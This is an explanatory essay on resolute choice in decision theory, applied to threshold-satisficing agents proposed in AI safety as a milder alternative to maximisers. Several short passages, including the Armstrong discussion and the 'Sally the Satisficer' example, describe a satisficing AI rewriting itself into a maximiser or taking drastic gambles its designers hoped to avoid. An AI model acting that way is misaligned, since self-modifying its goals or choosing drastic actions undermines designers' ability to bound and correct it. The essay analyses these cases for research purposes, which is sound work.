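# Resolute Choice as a Remedy for Agents That Satisfice on Expected Value

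## What a threshold satisficer is, and how it comes to drop its own plan

Resolute choice is a philosophical theory of decision-making over time. A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and carries it out, even at points where it would do something else if it considered only what lay ahead. Edward McClennen set out the theory in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Satisficing, a word Herbert Simon brought into economics in the 1950s, means taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

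A satisficer can adopt a plan that meets its standard, then later, once some of the uncertainty is resolved, apply the same standard to its remaining options and do something the plan ruled out. Resolute choice looks well suited to fixing this problem. The problem matters for AI safety because researchers have proposed satisficing as a milder aim than maximising for powerful systems.

### Lotteries, plans and thresholds

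In decision theory, a lottery is an option fully described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of 50 and otherwise nothing is a lottery, and so is 5 for sure. The expected value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability, so both of these lotteries have an expected value of 5. The numbers measure how good the outcomes are on the agent's scale (economists call this utility) and need not be money. The average is meaningful only if the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. If Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff is at 1, someone who finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has placed Bangkok at 3/4.

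Many decisions involve a series of choices and chance events. A plan specifies what to do at every decision point the agent might reach. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, also calls it a strategy, and writers on AI call it a policy. Once the agent has fixed a plan, only chance determines the outcome, so the plan is a lottery with an expected value. Judging a plan ex ante means calculating that value at the start, before any uncertainty is resolved.

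A maximiser always picks an option with the highest expected value. A threshold satisficer counts every option with expected value at or above a fixed level as good enough, and is indifferent among them. Its rule doesn't determine which of these options it takes, so something else must, such as a random draw or the order in which the options turn up.

The name "satisficer" is also used for an agent that always prefers more to less but settles once it has enough. Armstrong (2011) leans towards this picture in a reply to readers of his LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, where he describes an agent that is content with an outcome though it might prefer a better one. Given a choice between 20 and 10, such an agent would prefer the 20 but may take the 10 anyway. A threshold satisficer does not prefer the 20, so it has more trouble with plans, because it has no preference to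 bring it back to the larger prize.

*Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* points out that a maximiser with a ceiling on its utility is also different from a threshold satisficer. The capped maximiser trims each outcome to the ceiling before averaging, whereas the threshold satisficer averages the untrimmed outcomes and compares the result with its threshold. Suppose the ceiling and the threshold are both 10, and each agent is offered a 12% chance of 100, otherwise 0. The threshold satisficer calculates an expected value of 12 and accepts. The capped maximiser counts the 100 as 10, so it values the gamble at 1.2 and would prefer a sure 2. One of Armstrong's readers gave the extreme example of a threshold satisficer that needs nine paperclips and would be content with a one-in-10^100 chance of 10^101 of them. But the capped agent is still a maximiser, and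 Armstrong pictures it obsessively counting the paperclips it already has to remove any remaining doubt.

Worries about that kind of zeal led AI safety researchers to agents with limited goals. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so a system pursues a stand-in, and a system that maximises a stand-in often finds extreme ways to score well on it. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design agents that only have to bring certain expected totals into an acceptable range, and use the remaining freedom to favour cautious actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent that maximises virtually any fixed objective over outcomes does worse than one acting with no information, while random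 or simple behaviour stays safe. Their theorem supports satisficing only indirectly, because the restraint they study is a limit on capability. A modest goal also doesn't guarantee restraint. As Armstrong himself argued, a satisficer can meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser, which may be easy for a system able to rewrite itself.

The definition also does not cover the case where no option reaches the threshold, which needs its own rule. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that the agent maximise until it reaches the threshold. Learning systems also face this problem. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a learner whose target is too high treats every option as unsatisfactory and never stops exploring. The paper compares it with a version that adjusts its target based on what it observes.

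### The coin example

Set the threshold at 10 and toss a fair coin. On heads the agent picks 20 or 10, either of them for sure. Tails comes in two versions. In version A, tails gives 2 and no choice. In version B, tails offers 2 for sure or a drastic gamble, a 12% chance of 100 and otherwise 0, with an expected value of 12. These are all the plans, with their values ex ante:

| Plan | Version A | Version B |
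|---|---|---|
| 20 on heads, 2 on tails | 11 | 11 |
| 10 on heads, 2 on tails | 6 | 6 |
| 20 on heads, gamble on tails | not on offer | 16 |
| 10 on heads, gamble on tails | not on offer | 11 |

Suppose the agent adopts the plan "20 on heads, 2 on tails". Its expected value is half of 20 plus half of 2, or 11, so it passes in both versions. The 2 on tails is well below the threshold of 10, but the 20 on heads makes up the shortfall.

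After the coin lands, the agent judges its remaining options afresh. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012), which studies rules that return a set of acceptable options, describes this approach to a later stage, in which the past is discarded and what remains is solved as a separate problem.

In version A, if the coin lands heads, the agent can choose 20 or 10. Both reach the threshold, so the agent is indifferent and may take the 10. If it would always take the 10, the whole is worth 6. If it would take the 10 with probability q, the whole is worth 11 − 5q, which falls below the threshold once q exceeds one in five. If it would settle the tie with a second fair coin, the whole is worth 8.5.

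An agent that takes the 10 after heads meets its threshold on that run, but the threshold applied to the whole gamble, including tails. The tails payoff was acceptable only because heads could yield 20. Over many tosses, an agent that always takes the 10 after heads averages 6, when it could have averaged 11.

In version B, if the coin lands tails, the sure 2 falls below the threshold and the gamble, with an expected value of 12, meets it. An agent that judges afresh therefore has to gamble. With 20 on heads, this raises the expected value of the whole plan from 11 to 16, but it also widens the spread of outcomes. The original plan ended in either 20 or 2, whereas the agent now has a 44% chance of getting nothing and only a 6% chance of getting 100. The gamble's expected value also doesn't reflect that it is "drastic", meaning the kind of action a designer hoped a modest goal would make unnecessary.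 The agent had a good enough plan that avoided such action, but it takes the drastic option anyway because its remaining prospects on tails looked poor. If the chance of winning is cut to 9%, neither option meets the threshold. The separate rule for shortfalls then applies, and an agent that maximises when it is short will still gamble, since 9 is more than 2.

### Where the independence axiom fails

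Both versions stem from a departure from the independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, must not change their ranking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, if B is at least as good as A, then for any C and p, B with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as A with probability p and C otherwise. The idea is that C is common to both mixtures and so should cancel out.

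For a threshold satisficer, the shared outcome doesn't cancel. The agent ranks 20 and 10 equally because both are acceptable. In version A, the coin mixes each of them half and half with 2, which gives expected values of 11 and 6. Only 11 is acceptable, so the agent no longer ranks the two options equally.

Version B breaks the independence axiom in the opposite direction. *Expected utility without the independence axiom* states the axiom for strict preference: if A is better than B, then A mixed with C must be better than B mixed with C. On tails, the gamble is strictly better than 2 because it meets the threshold and 2 does not. When each is mixed half and half with 20, their expected values are 16 and 11. Both meet the threshold, so the agent no longer prefers the gamble.

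A threshold satisficer can violate independence and still satisfy the other three axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent satisfying all four ranks lotteries by expected utility. Suppose the agent maximises when it is short of the threshold, so that it ranks lotteries by expected value up to 10 and treats any higher expected value as 10. Then, as those three axioms require, it can compare any two lotteries, its rankings never run in a circle, and whenever B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. But because the agent violates independence, the theorem cannot be used to derive a utility scale from its preferences, so the designer has to supply one.

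People break the axiom as well. In the Allais paradox, many prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, although the only change is to remove the same 66% chance of $2,400 from both options. McClennen proposed resolute choice to defend people whose preferences break the axiom. A threshold satisficer breaks it for a simpler reason, which is that it is indifferent to extra expected value above its threshold, but the consequence over time is the same.

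*On The Independence Axiom* explains that consequence with a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that an agent must satisfy independence if its choices are both dynamically consistent and separable. An agent's choices are dynamically consistent if it does at each later point what its original plan prescribed. They are separable if they depend only on what can still happen, not on branches already ruled out. A threshold satisficer doesn't satisfy independence, so in some situations, including the coin example, its choices cannot have both properties.

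### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive chooser takes whatever looks acceptable at each point, without foreseeing its later changes of mind. The agent that judged afresh in the coin example was naive. It adopted the plan "20 on heads, 2 on tails" as though that ensured it would follow the plan, but as Jaffray observes, an agent can enforce only its immediate decision. In version A it may then take the 10, and in version B it gambles on tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a case similar to version A, from the philosopher John Broome. Abraham cannot rank obeying God against saving his son Isaac, so he may reasonably set out for the mountain to sacrifice him and, for the same reason, turn back at its foot. Each decision is defensible, but together they leave him with a son who no longer trusts him, which is worse than never having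 set out. Abraham's options are too different to compare, whereas the satisficer's are tied, but in both cases nothing makes the agent's later choice follow its earlier one.

A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks only among plans it will in fact carry out. Ulysses is the standard example. He foresees that the sirens will win him over, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. In version A, foresight alone changes nothing, because the agent has no decision to make before the toss. But suppose it could bind itself in advance to take the 20 by giving up half a point. The plan as a whole would then be worth 10.5, which passes the threshold. If the agent expects to settle the tie on heads at random, the plan is worth only 8.5 without binding, so it binds itself.

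A reader of Armstrong's post, BruceyB, devised a case in which the binding takes a more worrying form. Sally the Satisficer, with a threshold of 9, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, which gives the game an expected value of 8.5. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, the kind of agent that satisficing was supposed to replace, because this raises the expected value to 9 and meets her threshold.

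In version B, sophistication changes little. The agent foresees that it will gamble on tails, so it rules out both plans that yield 2 on tails. The remaining plans are worth 16 and 11. Both meet its threshold, so it has no reason to pay to bind itself, and it still gambles if tails comes up.

An example of Jaffray's shows that foresight can also be wasteful. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and the agent dislikes unknown odds. After a coin toss, it can bet on red or, for a tiny bonus, on black if the coin landed heads and yellow if it landed tails. Before the toss, the plan to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails has exactly a one-third chance of winning whatever the proportion, so the bonus makes it the best plan. After the toss, the odds of winning that bet are unknown, and the agent would switch to red. Because it foresees this,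 it settles at the outset for another bet, which pays slightly less than the abandoned plan whatever happens.

A resolute chooser carries out the plan it adopted at the start, even when it would otherwise choose differently. In version A it takes the 20 on heads because the plan says to, and the expected value of the whole plan stays at 11. In version B it takes the 2 on tails, although 2 falls below the threshold and the gamble meets it. The agent gives up separability, since its choice on tails depends on a 20 that it can no longer win. McClennen argued that giving this up can be rational because the agent does better by its own standards. Ulysses is a poor model here because the sirens' song changes what he wants, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats resolute choice as out of place in his case. The satisficer's threshold is 10 both before and after the toss. However,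 resoluteness does not determine which plan the agent adopts. Three plans meet the threshold in version B, and two of them include the gamble, so a resolute agent that had adopted either of those would gamble.

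## McClennen's theory of resolute choice and the case for it

In *Connections* (1990), a late chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen presents resolute choice as a solution for agents who evaluate options in a way that cannot be reconciled with expected utility, and who therefore risk dropping their own plans. A threshold satisficer fits his framework easily, because it doesn't assume that the agent looks for the best plan. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out McClennen's definitions, which start from the set of plans the agent judges acceptable, by whatever criterion it uses.

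### How independence follows from three other principles

Hammond (1988) showed that choices can't be both dynamically consistent and separable unless they satisfy independence. His result also assumes the reduction of compound lotteries, under which the number of stages in a gamble makes no difference to its value. For example, a half chance of a half chance of 100 is exactly as good as a one-in-four chance of 100.

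Suppose that a chance event with probability p gives the agent a choice between lotteries A and B, and that otherwise it gets a third lottery, C. The agent can plan to take A or plan to take B. The derivation then has three steps:

1. By reduction, the plan to take A amounts to a mixture of A and C, and the plan to take B amounts to a mixture of B and C at the same odds. At the start, the agent therefore prefers the plan to take A exactly when it prefers the mixture containing A.
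2. By dynamic consistency, if the chance event occurs, the agent takes A exactly when it preferred the plan to take A.
3. By separability, the agent chooses at that point as if someone had offered it A and B on their own. It therefore takes A exactly when it prefers A to B.

It follows that the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers the mixture containing A to the mixture containing B. The steps don't depend on what C is or on the size of p, so this is the independence axiom. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, states as a theorem that if an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and it accepts reduction and separability, then it is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence. Hammond calls separability "consequentialism", using the word in a narrower sense than it has in ethics.

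A 1968 example from Howard Raiffa, retold by Lotito, shows why these principles are attractive. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and a player will draw one at 9:00. An orange ball wins a prize that the player already knows. A white ball brings a choice, at 9:05, between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 the player has to announce what they would choose after a white ball. Should the choice depend on what the orange prize was? Should the announcement at 8:55 differ from the choice at 9:05? Someone with the usual Allais preferences can't answer no to both questions, even though that answer seems right. They announce the sure million if the orange prize is $1 million, but the gamble if the orange prize is nothing.

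A threshold satisficer runs into the same difficulty in two ways. McClennen's version of dynamic consistency requires that, at every point, the options the agent finds acceptable on arrival are exactly those that acceptable plans call for there. In version A of the coin example, the agent's standard becomes too loose after heads, and it accepts the 10 although no acceptable plan included it. In version B, the standard becomes too strict after tails, and the agent no longer accepts the 2 although an acceptable plan called for it.

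### What each kind of chooser gives up

An agent that violates independence must give up at least one of the three principles. Some agents can drop reduction, and Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate it, although doing so makes it awkward to calculate with probabilities in a decision tree. A threshold satisficer can't drop reduction, because it judges gambles by their expected value, which doesn't depend on how many stages they have.

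McClennen compares the remaining possibilities in a single decision tree, built from lotteries that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used. The agent prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but it prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. At the start, it can take a side bet that pays $2,401 with a 34% chance and $1 otherwise. If it declines, it has a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of getting to choose between $2,400 for sure and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. At the start, the agent most prefers the plan to decline the side bet and later take the gamble, which gives it a 33% chance of $2,500. It likes the side bet next, and least of all the plan to decline and later take the sure $2,400, which gives it a 34% chance of $2,400.

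| Chooser | What it does | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines the side bet, planning to gamble, then takes the sure $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees this and takes the side bet | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Declines the side bet and then gambles as planned | 33% chance of $2,500 |

The naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency and ends up with a lottery that is a dollar worse than the side bet whether or not the 34% chance comes up. The resolute chooser turns down the sure $2,400 but would take it if someone offered it the same two options on their own, so it gives up separability.

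In McClennen's account, the sophisticated chooser treats a plan differently depending on whether it can fix the plan with a single choice at the start or must make two choices to complete it. It would press a button that committed it to the gamble, but without the button it rejects the plan because it expects not to carry it out. Etchart-Vincent instead counts this as a failure of dynamic consistency, since the agent never implements the plan it likes best. The two accounts classify the problem differently, but in both the agent settles for something it likes less than what the resolute chooser gets.

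### Machina and McClennen on giving up separability

The economist Mark Machina (1989) also rejected separability, but for a different reason. Preferences that violate independence are not separable, so he saw no justification for assuming that they become separable halfway through a decision tree. On his view, a risk the agent has borne still matters even if the feared or hoped-for outcome never happened. For example, a mother who has tossed a coin to decide which of her children gets a present can refuse to toss it again for the loser, because the loser has already had a chance.

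Formally, the agent still evaluates the whole original lottery, including branches that can no longer occur, at their original probabilities. After heads in version A, a satisficer of this kind compares "20 on heads, 2 on tails", worth 11, with "10 on heads, 2 on tails", worth 6. Only the first reaches the threshold, so it strictly prefers the 20. After tails in version B, it compares 11 with 16, finds both acceptable and is indifferent, so its preferences no longer require it to gamble but still permit it to.

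Lotito describes McClennen's agent as still having the preferences that cause the trouble, but acting on its resolve in spite of them. McClennen therefore has to explain why an agent would do this, and Etchart-Vincent observes that Machina's approach bypasses this question. Lotito nevertheless treats McClennen's and Machina's agents as the same kind of agent because they make the same choices.

Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, define the shared idea as resolute conditioning. Suppose an agent has a plan and learns that an event has happened. It now prefers one option to another exactly when, at the start, it would have preferred the plan with the first option inserted at this point to the plan with the second. An agent with these preferences always wants to continue with a plan that was best at the start.

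The reverse isn't guaranteed, because an agent might find nothing to improve in any single branch of its plan and yet have overlooked a better plan that differs in several branches at once. Grant and colleagues prove that this can't happen if, and only if, the agent's preferences satisfy decomposability. This means that if changing the plan only inside an event doesn't improve it, and changing it only outside the event doesn't either, then making both changes doesn't improve it. A threshold satisficer that maximises when its plan falls short of the threshold meets this condition. If the plan already reaches the threshold, no change counts as an improvement. If it falls short, only a rise in expected value counts, and the effects of the two changes add up. Such an agent can therefore check its plan one branch at a time, as long as it measures each change by its effect on the whole plan.

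McClennen's writing supports two readings of resoluteness. Etchart-Vincent quotes him describing it in 1997 both as "a special capacity to relate to the future" and as taking "a more holistic view of the decision problem". The first phrase suggests an ability to bind oneself, something like strength of will, which an agent may lack. The second suggests that the agent considers the whole decision tree, so that what counts as a good choice at one point depends on branches elsewhere. An agent that evaluates its options this way isn't tempted, so it needs no willpower.

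The readings differ in version B. An agent with the ability to bind itself takes the 2 on tails even though it now judges that the 2 is not good enough. An agent that is sensitive to the whole tree doesn't make that judgement, but it also finds the gamble acceptable, so it still needs a rule for ties to keep to the plan.

### The cost of sophisticated choice

McClennen defends resolute choice on the pragmatic ground that resolute agents do better. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), another chapter of his book, restates his central charge against sophisticated choosers, that they will sometimes pay for a service they could perform for themselves. In the $2,500 tree, someone could offer to hold the agent to its preferred plan for a small fee. The sophisticated chooser accepts, because it prefers the plan to the side bet even after the fee. It then follows the same plan as the resolute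 chooser, but is poorer by the fee whatever happens.

The satisficer that gave up half a point to bind itself in version A did the same thing. It ends with 19.5 or 1.5, whereas a resolute satisficer ends with 20 or 2. However, McClennen's charge is weaker here, because losing points matters to a threshold satisficer only if the loss puts its plan below the threshold. Giving up 1.5 points to bind itself would do that, since the plan would then be worth 9.5, whereas a resolute satisficer would keep the full 11.

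In Jaffray's urn example, a sophisticated chooser takes a worse plan even when nobody is selling anything. To calculate the loss, suppose a winning bet pays 100. The agent then values a bet on red, which has a known one-third chance of winning, at 33.3. It values either a bet on black or a bet on yellow, whose odds are unknown, at less than that. Jaffray doesn't specify how much less, so this example uses 25. The agent also gets a bonus for betting on black after heads and yellow after tails, whether or not the bet wins. The bonus is 2 if the agent waits for the toss before betting, but only 1 if it commits beforehand.

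Before the toss, the plan's overall odds are known to be one in three, so waiting and then betting on black or yellow is worth 35.3. After the toss, the same bet with its bonus is worth only 27, so the agent would switch to red, which is worth 33.3. A sophisticated chooser therefore compares 33.3 for red with 34.3 for committing in advance, and commits. It receives 101 when the plan it rejected would have paid 102, and 1 when that plan would have paid 2.

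The resolute chooser gets the 102 or 2, but Jaffray shows that its choice after heads depends on what it would have been offered after tails. Suppose the bet on yellow after tails is replaced with another bet on black, and the option of committing in advance is removed. Betting on black after both results no longer has known odds, so the best plan at the start is to bet on red throughout. After heads, the agent faces the same two bets as before but now chooses red, and someone who watched only that part of the tree could not explain the difference.

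To explain why the later agent should go along with the plan, McClennen describes the agent at different times as a series of selves that can cooperate. In his view, resoluteness is feasible when both the earlier and the later self can expect to benefit from it. The urn case meets this condition. At the start, the resolute plan is worth 35.3 and the sophisticated plan 34.3. After heads, the later self values the resolute plan's bet at 27. If the earlier self had not trusted it, it would hold the same bet with the smaller bonus, worth 26. But the later self could do better still by betraying that trust and betting on red, which is worth 33.3. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, takes McClennen to mean that the later self has an incentive to honour the resolve when resoluteness gives the best outcome for the selves together. This makes the arrangement resemble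 a cooperative agreement between two people, in which the one who moves last can defect.

In the coin example, the cooperation argument supports resoluteness in version A but not in version B. In version A, the earlier self needs the 20, and the later self gives up nothing by taking it, since 20 and 10 are both good enough. In version B, a sophisticated satisficer gambles if the coin lands tails. Resoluteness would make the later self after tails worse off, leaving it with 2 instead of a gamble worth 12. The earlier self doesn't gain by its own standard, because plans worth 11 and 16 are equally acceptable to it. Any reason to keep to the 2 must come from elsewhere, such as a designer's wish to avoid drastic actions.

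### The self-torturer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. This can happen without any uncertainty. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), Warren Quinn imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. Once a week he may turn it up by one step and collect $10,000. He can never turn it down, although he can briefly try other settings before each decision.

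Each week, he prefers to go up one more step because it brings $10,000 and no increase in pain that he can notice. If he takes all 1,000 steps, he ends up with $10 million and in such agony that he would give back all the money to return to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences therefore run in a circle, and no setting is best.

Quinn advises using the trials to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance, and then stopping there even though another step will look attractive when the time comes. The man can defend stopping at setting 150, say, as a good deal that leaves him much richer and in tolerable discomfort, though not as better than stopping at 151. In effect he adopts a satisficing plan and carries it out resolutely. Without the resolve, the plan achieves nothing, because the reason for going from 150 to 151 is as good as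 the reason for going from 149 to 150.

His rankings are cyclic, unlike those of the satisficer in the coin example. His case also supports McClennen's cooperation argument better than version B does. The self that stops at 150 forgoes a step it would have liked, but it spares all the later selves the higher dial settings that would otherwise follow.

### Whether anyone can do it

McClennen's comparison with sophisticated choice fails if agents can't carry out resolutions, an objection he takes up in *The feasibility of resolute choice*. According to the critics, an agent at a later point always chooses as it would if it were seeing the options for the first time. It can make resolutions but not keep them, so an agent that tries to be resolute will behave like a naive chooser. If the critics are right, the sophisticated chooser in the urn example didn't pass up a better plan, because that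 plan was never available.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is the best-known argument on this side. A billionaire offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day but do no lasting harm. They are paid in the morning if they formed the intention, whether or not they later drink. By the afternoon they have nothing to gain from drinking, and a person who foresees this at midnight may be unable to form the intention. Etchart-Vincent connects the puzzle with the philosopher Jon Elster's observation that people can't reach some states of mind by aiming at them. People can't fall asleep or be spontaneous by deciding to, and perhaps the same is true of being resolute.

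The psychologist George Ainslie (1986) argued that people hold themselves to private rules by treating each temptation as a test case. Someone who breaks the rule today has less reason to expect to keep it tomorrow, so the credibility of the long-term goal depends on each choice. Etchart-Vincent finds this convincing and adds that each success makes the next one easier. But this mechanism needs a long series of similar choices, so it can help the self-torturer, who faces a new temptation every week, more than it can help an agent that will face such a coin toss only once.

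Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, gives a more general reason for optimism. He treats a future self as only the part of the present mind that looks after the agent's later interests. Parts of one mind can't hide their intentions from one another, so bluffing and betrayal are harder than they are between people. By contrast, economists who model the selves as players in a non-cooperative game predict sophisticated choice. Jaffray concedes that a self on one branch has no obvious reason to care about what happens on the others, so he expects it to cooperate only up to a limit and builds that limit into his methods for choosing plans.

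### What people do in experiments

Economists have tried to find out whether people resemble naive, sophisticated or resolute choosers. They can classify only people who violate expected utility theory, because an expected utility maximiser never wants to leave its plan and so acts the same way whichever type it is.

Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1998) gave different groups of subjects different decision trees, similar in structure to McClennen's, to find out which principle people break when they violate independence. Behaviour differed between trees. Etchart-Vincent interprets this experiment and work by Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues (2000) as showing that people mostly respect separability and systematically violate dynamic consistency, which counts against resoluteness. But because each group in the 1998 experiment saw a different tree, the results don't show which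 subjects would have abandoned a plan of their own.

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, set out to classify individuals by these three types. At the University of York, 50 students faced 12 decision trees with prizes of up to £150. They made choices in each tree and also bid for the right to play it, in auctions among groups of five. The bids help identify types because a subject who foresees a change of mind should value the tree less than one who expects to carry out the best plan. Most subjects were classified as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few as sophisticated. Hey and Lotito point out that people in such experiments give a different answer about 25–35% of the time when asked the same question twice. Their statistical model allows for such errors, but a single departure from a plan can easily be a slip that looks like naivety.

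*Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) reports a simpler experiment, run in Rome. Subjects divided €40 between two options with known chances, such as 60% and 40%. A random draw with those chances picked one option, and the subject divided the money placed on it between two further options. After a second draw, the subject earned whatever they had placed on the option it picked. Each subject did this 27 times, once for each combination of 60%, 70% and 80% for the three chances involved, and was paid for one round chosen at random. Besides the usual types, Hey and Panaccione allowed for a "myopic" subject, who treats the first division as if it were the last. They classed the majority of subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and rather few as naive or myopic. The journal version is *Dynamic decision making* (2011).

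Naive subjects were the largest group in York but a small one in Rome, while sophisticated subjects were very few in York and a significant minority in Rome. Resolute subjects were numerous in both places, which is some evidence against the claim that nobody can be resolute. But how subjects are classified depends on the task and the model. Hey and Panaccione assumed a particular family of preferences, estimated each subject's version of it, and asked which type fitted best. They acknowledge that a subject who divides the money in proportion to the chances can't be distinguished from an expected utility maximiser with one particular utility function. All four types make the same choices if they have those preferences, so the subject's behaviour is no evidence of resolve.

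Even a correct classification does not show which of McClennen's two readings applies. Subjects count as resolute if their second division of the money matches what their initial preferences implied. They may have resisted a wish to change the plan, or they may never have had such a wish because, like Machina's agents, they kept the whole problem in mind. The second decision also came soon after the first, with little at stake, so a subject who stuck to the plan in Rome might still abandon one under the kind of pressure the self-torturer faces.

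Newer experiments use unknown odds, as in Jaffray's urn. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues repeated the two-stage division of money with ambiguous chances, paying one group of participants according to their choices but not the other. They sorted participants into myopic, resolute, sophisticated and expected utility types. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, which sorts subjects into resolute, naive and sophisticated types, also tests whether they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating probabilities on new information. It rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of them. When people revise their beliefs in some other way, they may change course partway through a problem because they now see the odds differently, and an experimenter who assumes Bayes' rule could mistake this for a failure to keep to a plan.

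## Whether it is rational to follow a plan one would now rather leave

McClennen defends resolute choice on the grounds that agents that keep to their plans end up with more of what they want. A critic can accept this and still deny that keeping to the plan is rational when the time comes to act on it. After tails in version B of the coin example, the satisficer must choose between a sure 2 and a gamble that it considers better. Its earlier plan to take the 2 doesn't obviously give it a reason to do so now.

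The most thorough critic is Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, who distinguishes six things that being resolute might mean and rejects all of them.

### What resoluteness is for

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what the offers would be. In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, a dean has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship because it pays much more, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it is more prestigious, and the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

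Foresight stops this pump, because a candidate who sees the last swap coming can refuse an earlier one. Gustafsson therefore uses a variant, the Upfront Money Pump, that works on agents with foresight. In the contracts example, the dean first asks for $20 to leave the full professorship alone. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post in exchange, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post. They would accept this last offer, since they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship. Knowing this, they would take the associate post one step earlier. So at the start they are choosing between paying $20 for the full professorship and ending up with the associate post, and they pay. If they had refused all three offers, they would have kept the full professorship for nothing.

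A resolute candidate plans to refuse everything and does so. If sticking to the plan is rational, falling into a money pump may show a lack of resolve rather than a fault in the agent's preferences. Gustafsson's case for the axioms of expected utility theory, including independence, would then fail, so he has to argue against resolute choice.

A threshold satisficer is harder to pump than the candidate because it minds fewer losses. Gustafsson notes that freely losing money isn't irrational for someone who doesn't prefer having more of it. But a threshold satisficer can still be pumped in version A if it must lose 1.5 points to bind itself and would otherwise settle the tie on heads at random. Binding itself is then worth 9.5 points, and not binding itself is worth 8.5. Both are below the threshold, so an agent that maximises in such cases will give up 1.5 points to bind itself to a plan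 it could have followed without losing any.

### Six versions of resoluteness

Gustafsson's six versions differ in how adopting a plan affects the agent. The table applies each to version B after tails, where the agent has planned to take the 2 but would prefer the gamble without the plan.

| Version | What adopting the plan does | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | Leaves the agent's preferences alone, but the agent follows the plan anyway | Takes the 2 while preferring the gamble |
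| Revision | Makes the agent prefer whatever the plan prescribes | Takes the 2, which it now prefers |
| Constraint | Makes the agent unable to deviate | Takes the 2 because it can't gamble |
| Second-order | Adds a higher-level preference for being steadfast, which moves the agent to act | Takes the 2 in order to be steadfast |
| Fine-grained | Makes keeping to the plan one of the things the agent cares about in an outcome | Prefers "2, having kept to the plan" to "the gamble, having dropped it" |
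| Conservative | Settles the matter only where the agent doesn't prefer to deviate | Gambles |

### Acting against a preference

Gustafsson objects to the counter-preferential version on the grounds that an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. If the agent has taken everything into account and still prefers to leave the plan, it has no remaining reason to stay. He finds this version in the work of David Gauthier and of Lara Buchak, whose *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends agents that violate independence.

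Gauthier, who called McClennen's book groundbreaking in *Assure and Threaten*, has the best-known reply. He judges an action by the plan or intention it belongs to, so if it was rational to adopt the plan, it is rational to carry it out. Without a limit, this principle would require an agent to go through with every plan that once looked good. Gauthier's limit, which Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, is that an agent may commit itself, and afterwards consider only actions compatible with the commitment, provided it expects its life to go better than if it had made no commitment at all.

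The candidate facing the dean passes this test. Without a plan they would have paid the $20, so they do better by refusing everything, even though at the last step they would prefer the assistant post. Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass. Suppose an employee threatens to resign unless they get a rise, and the employer refuses. Resigning would now leave them worse off than if they had never made the threat, so under this test they may stay.

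Under the test, the satisficer is also free to abandon the plan after tails in version B. If it keeps to the plan, it gets 2, whereas if it had made no commitment, it would have a gamble worth 12. Gauthier's argument therefore gives it no reason to take the 2.

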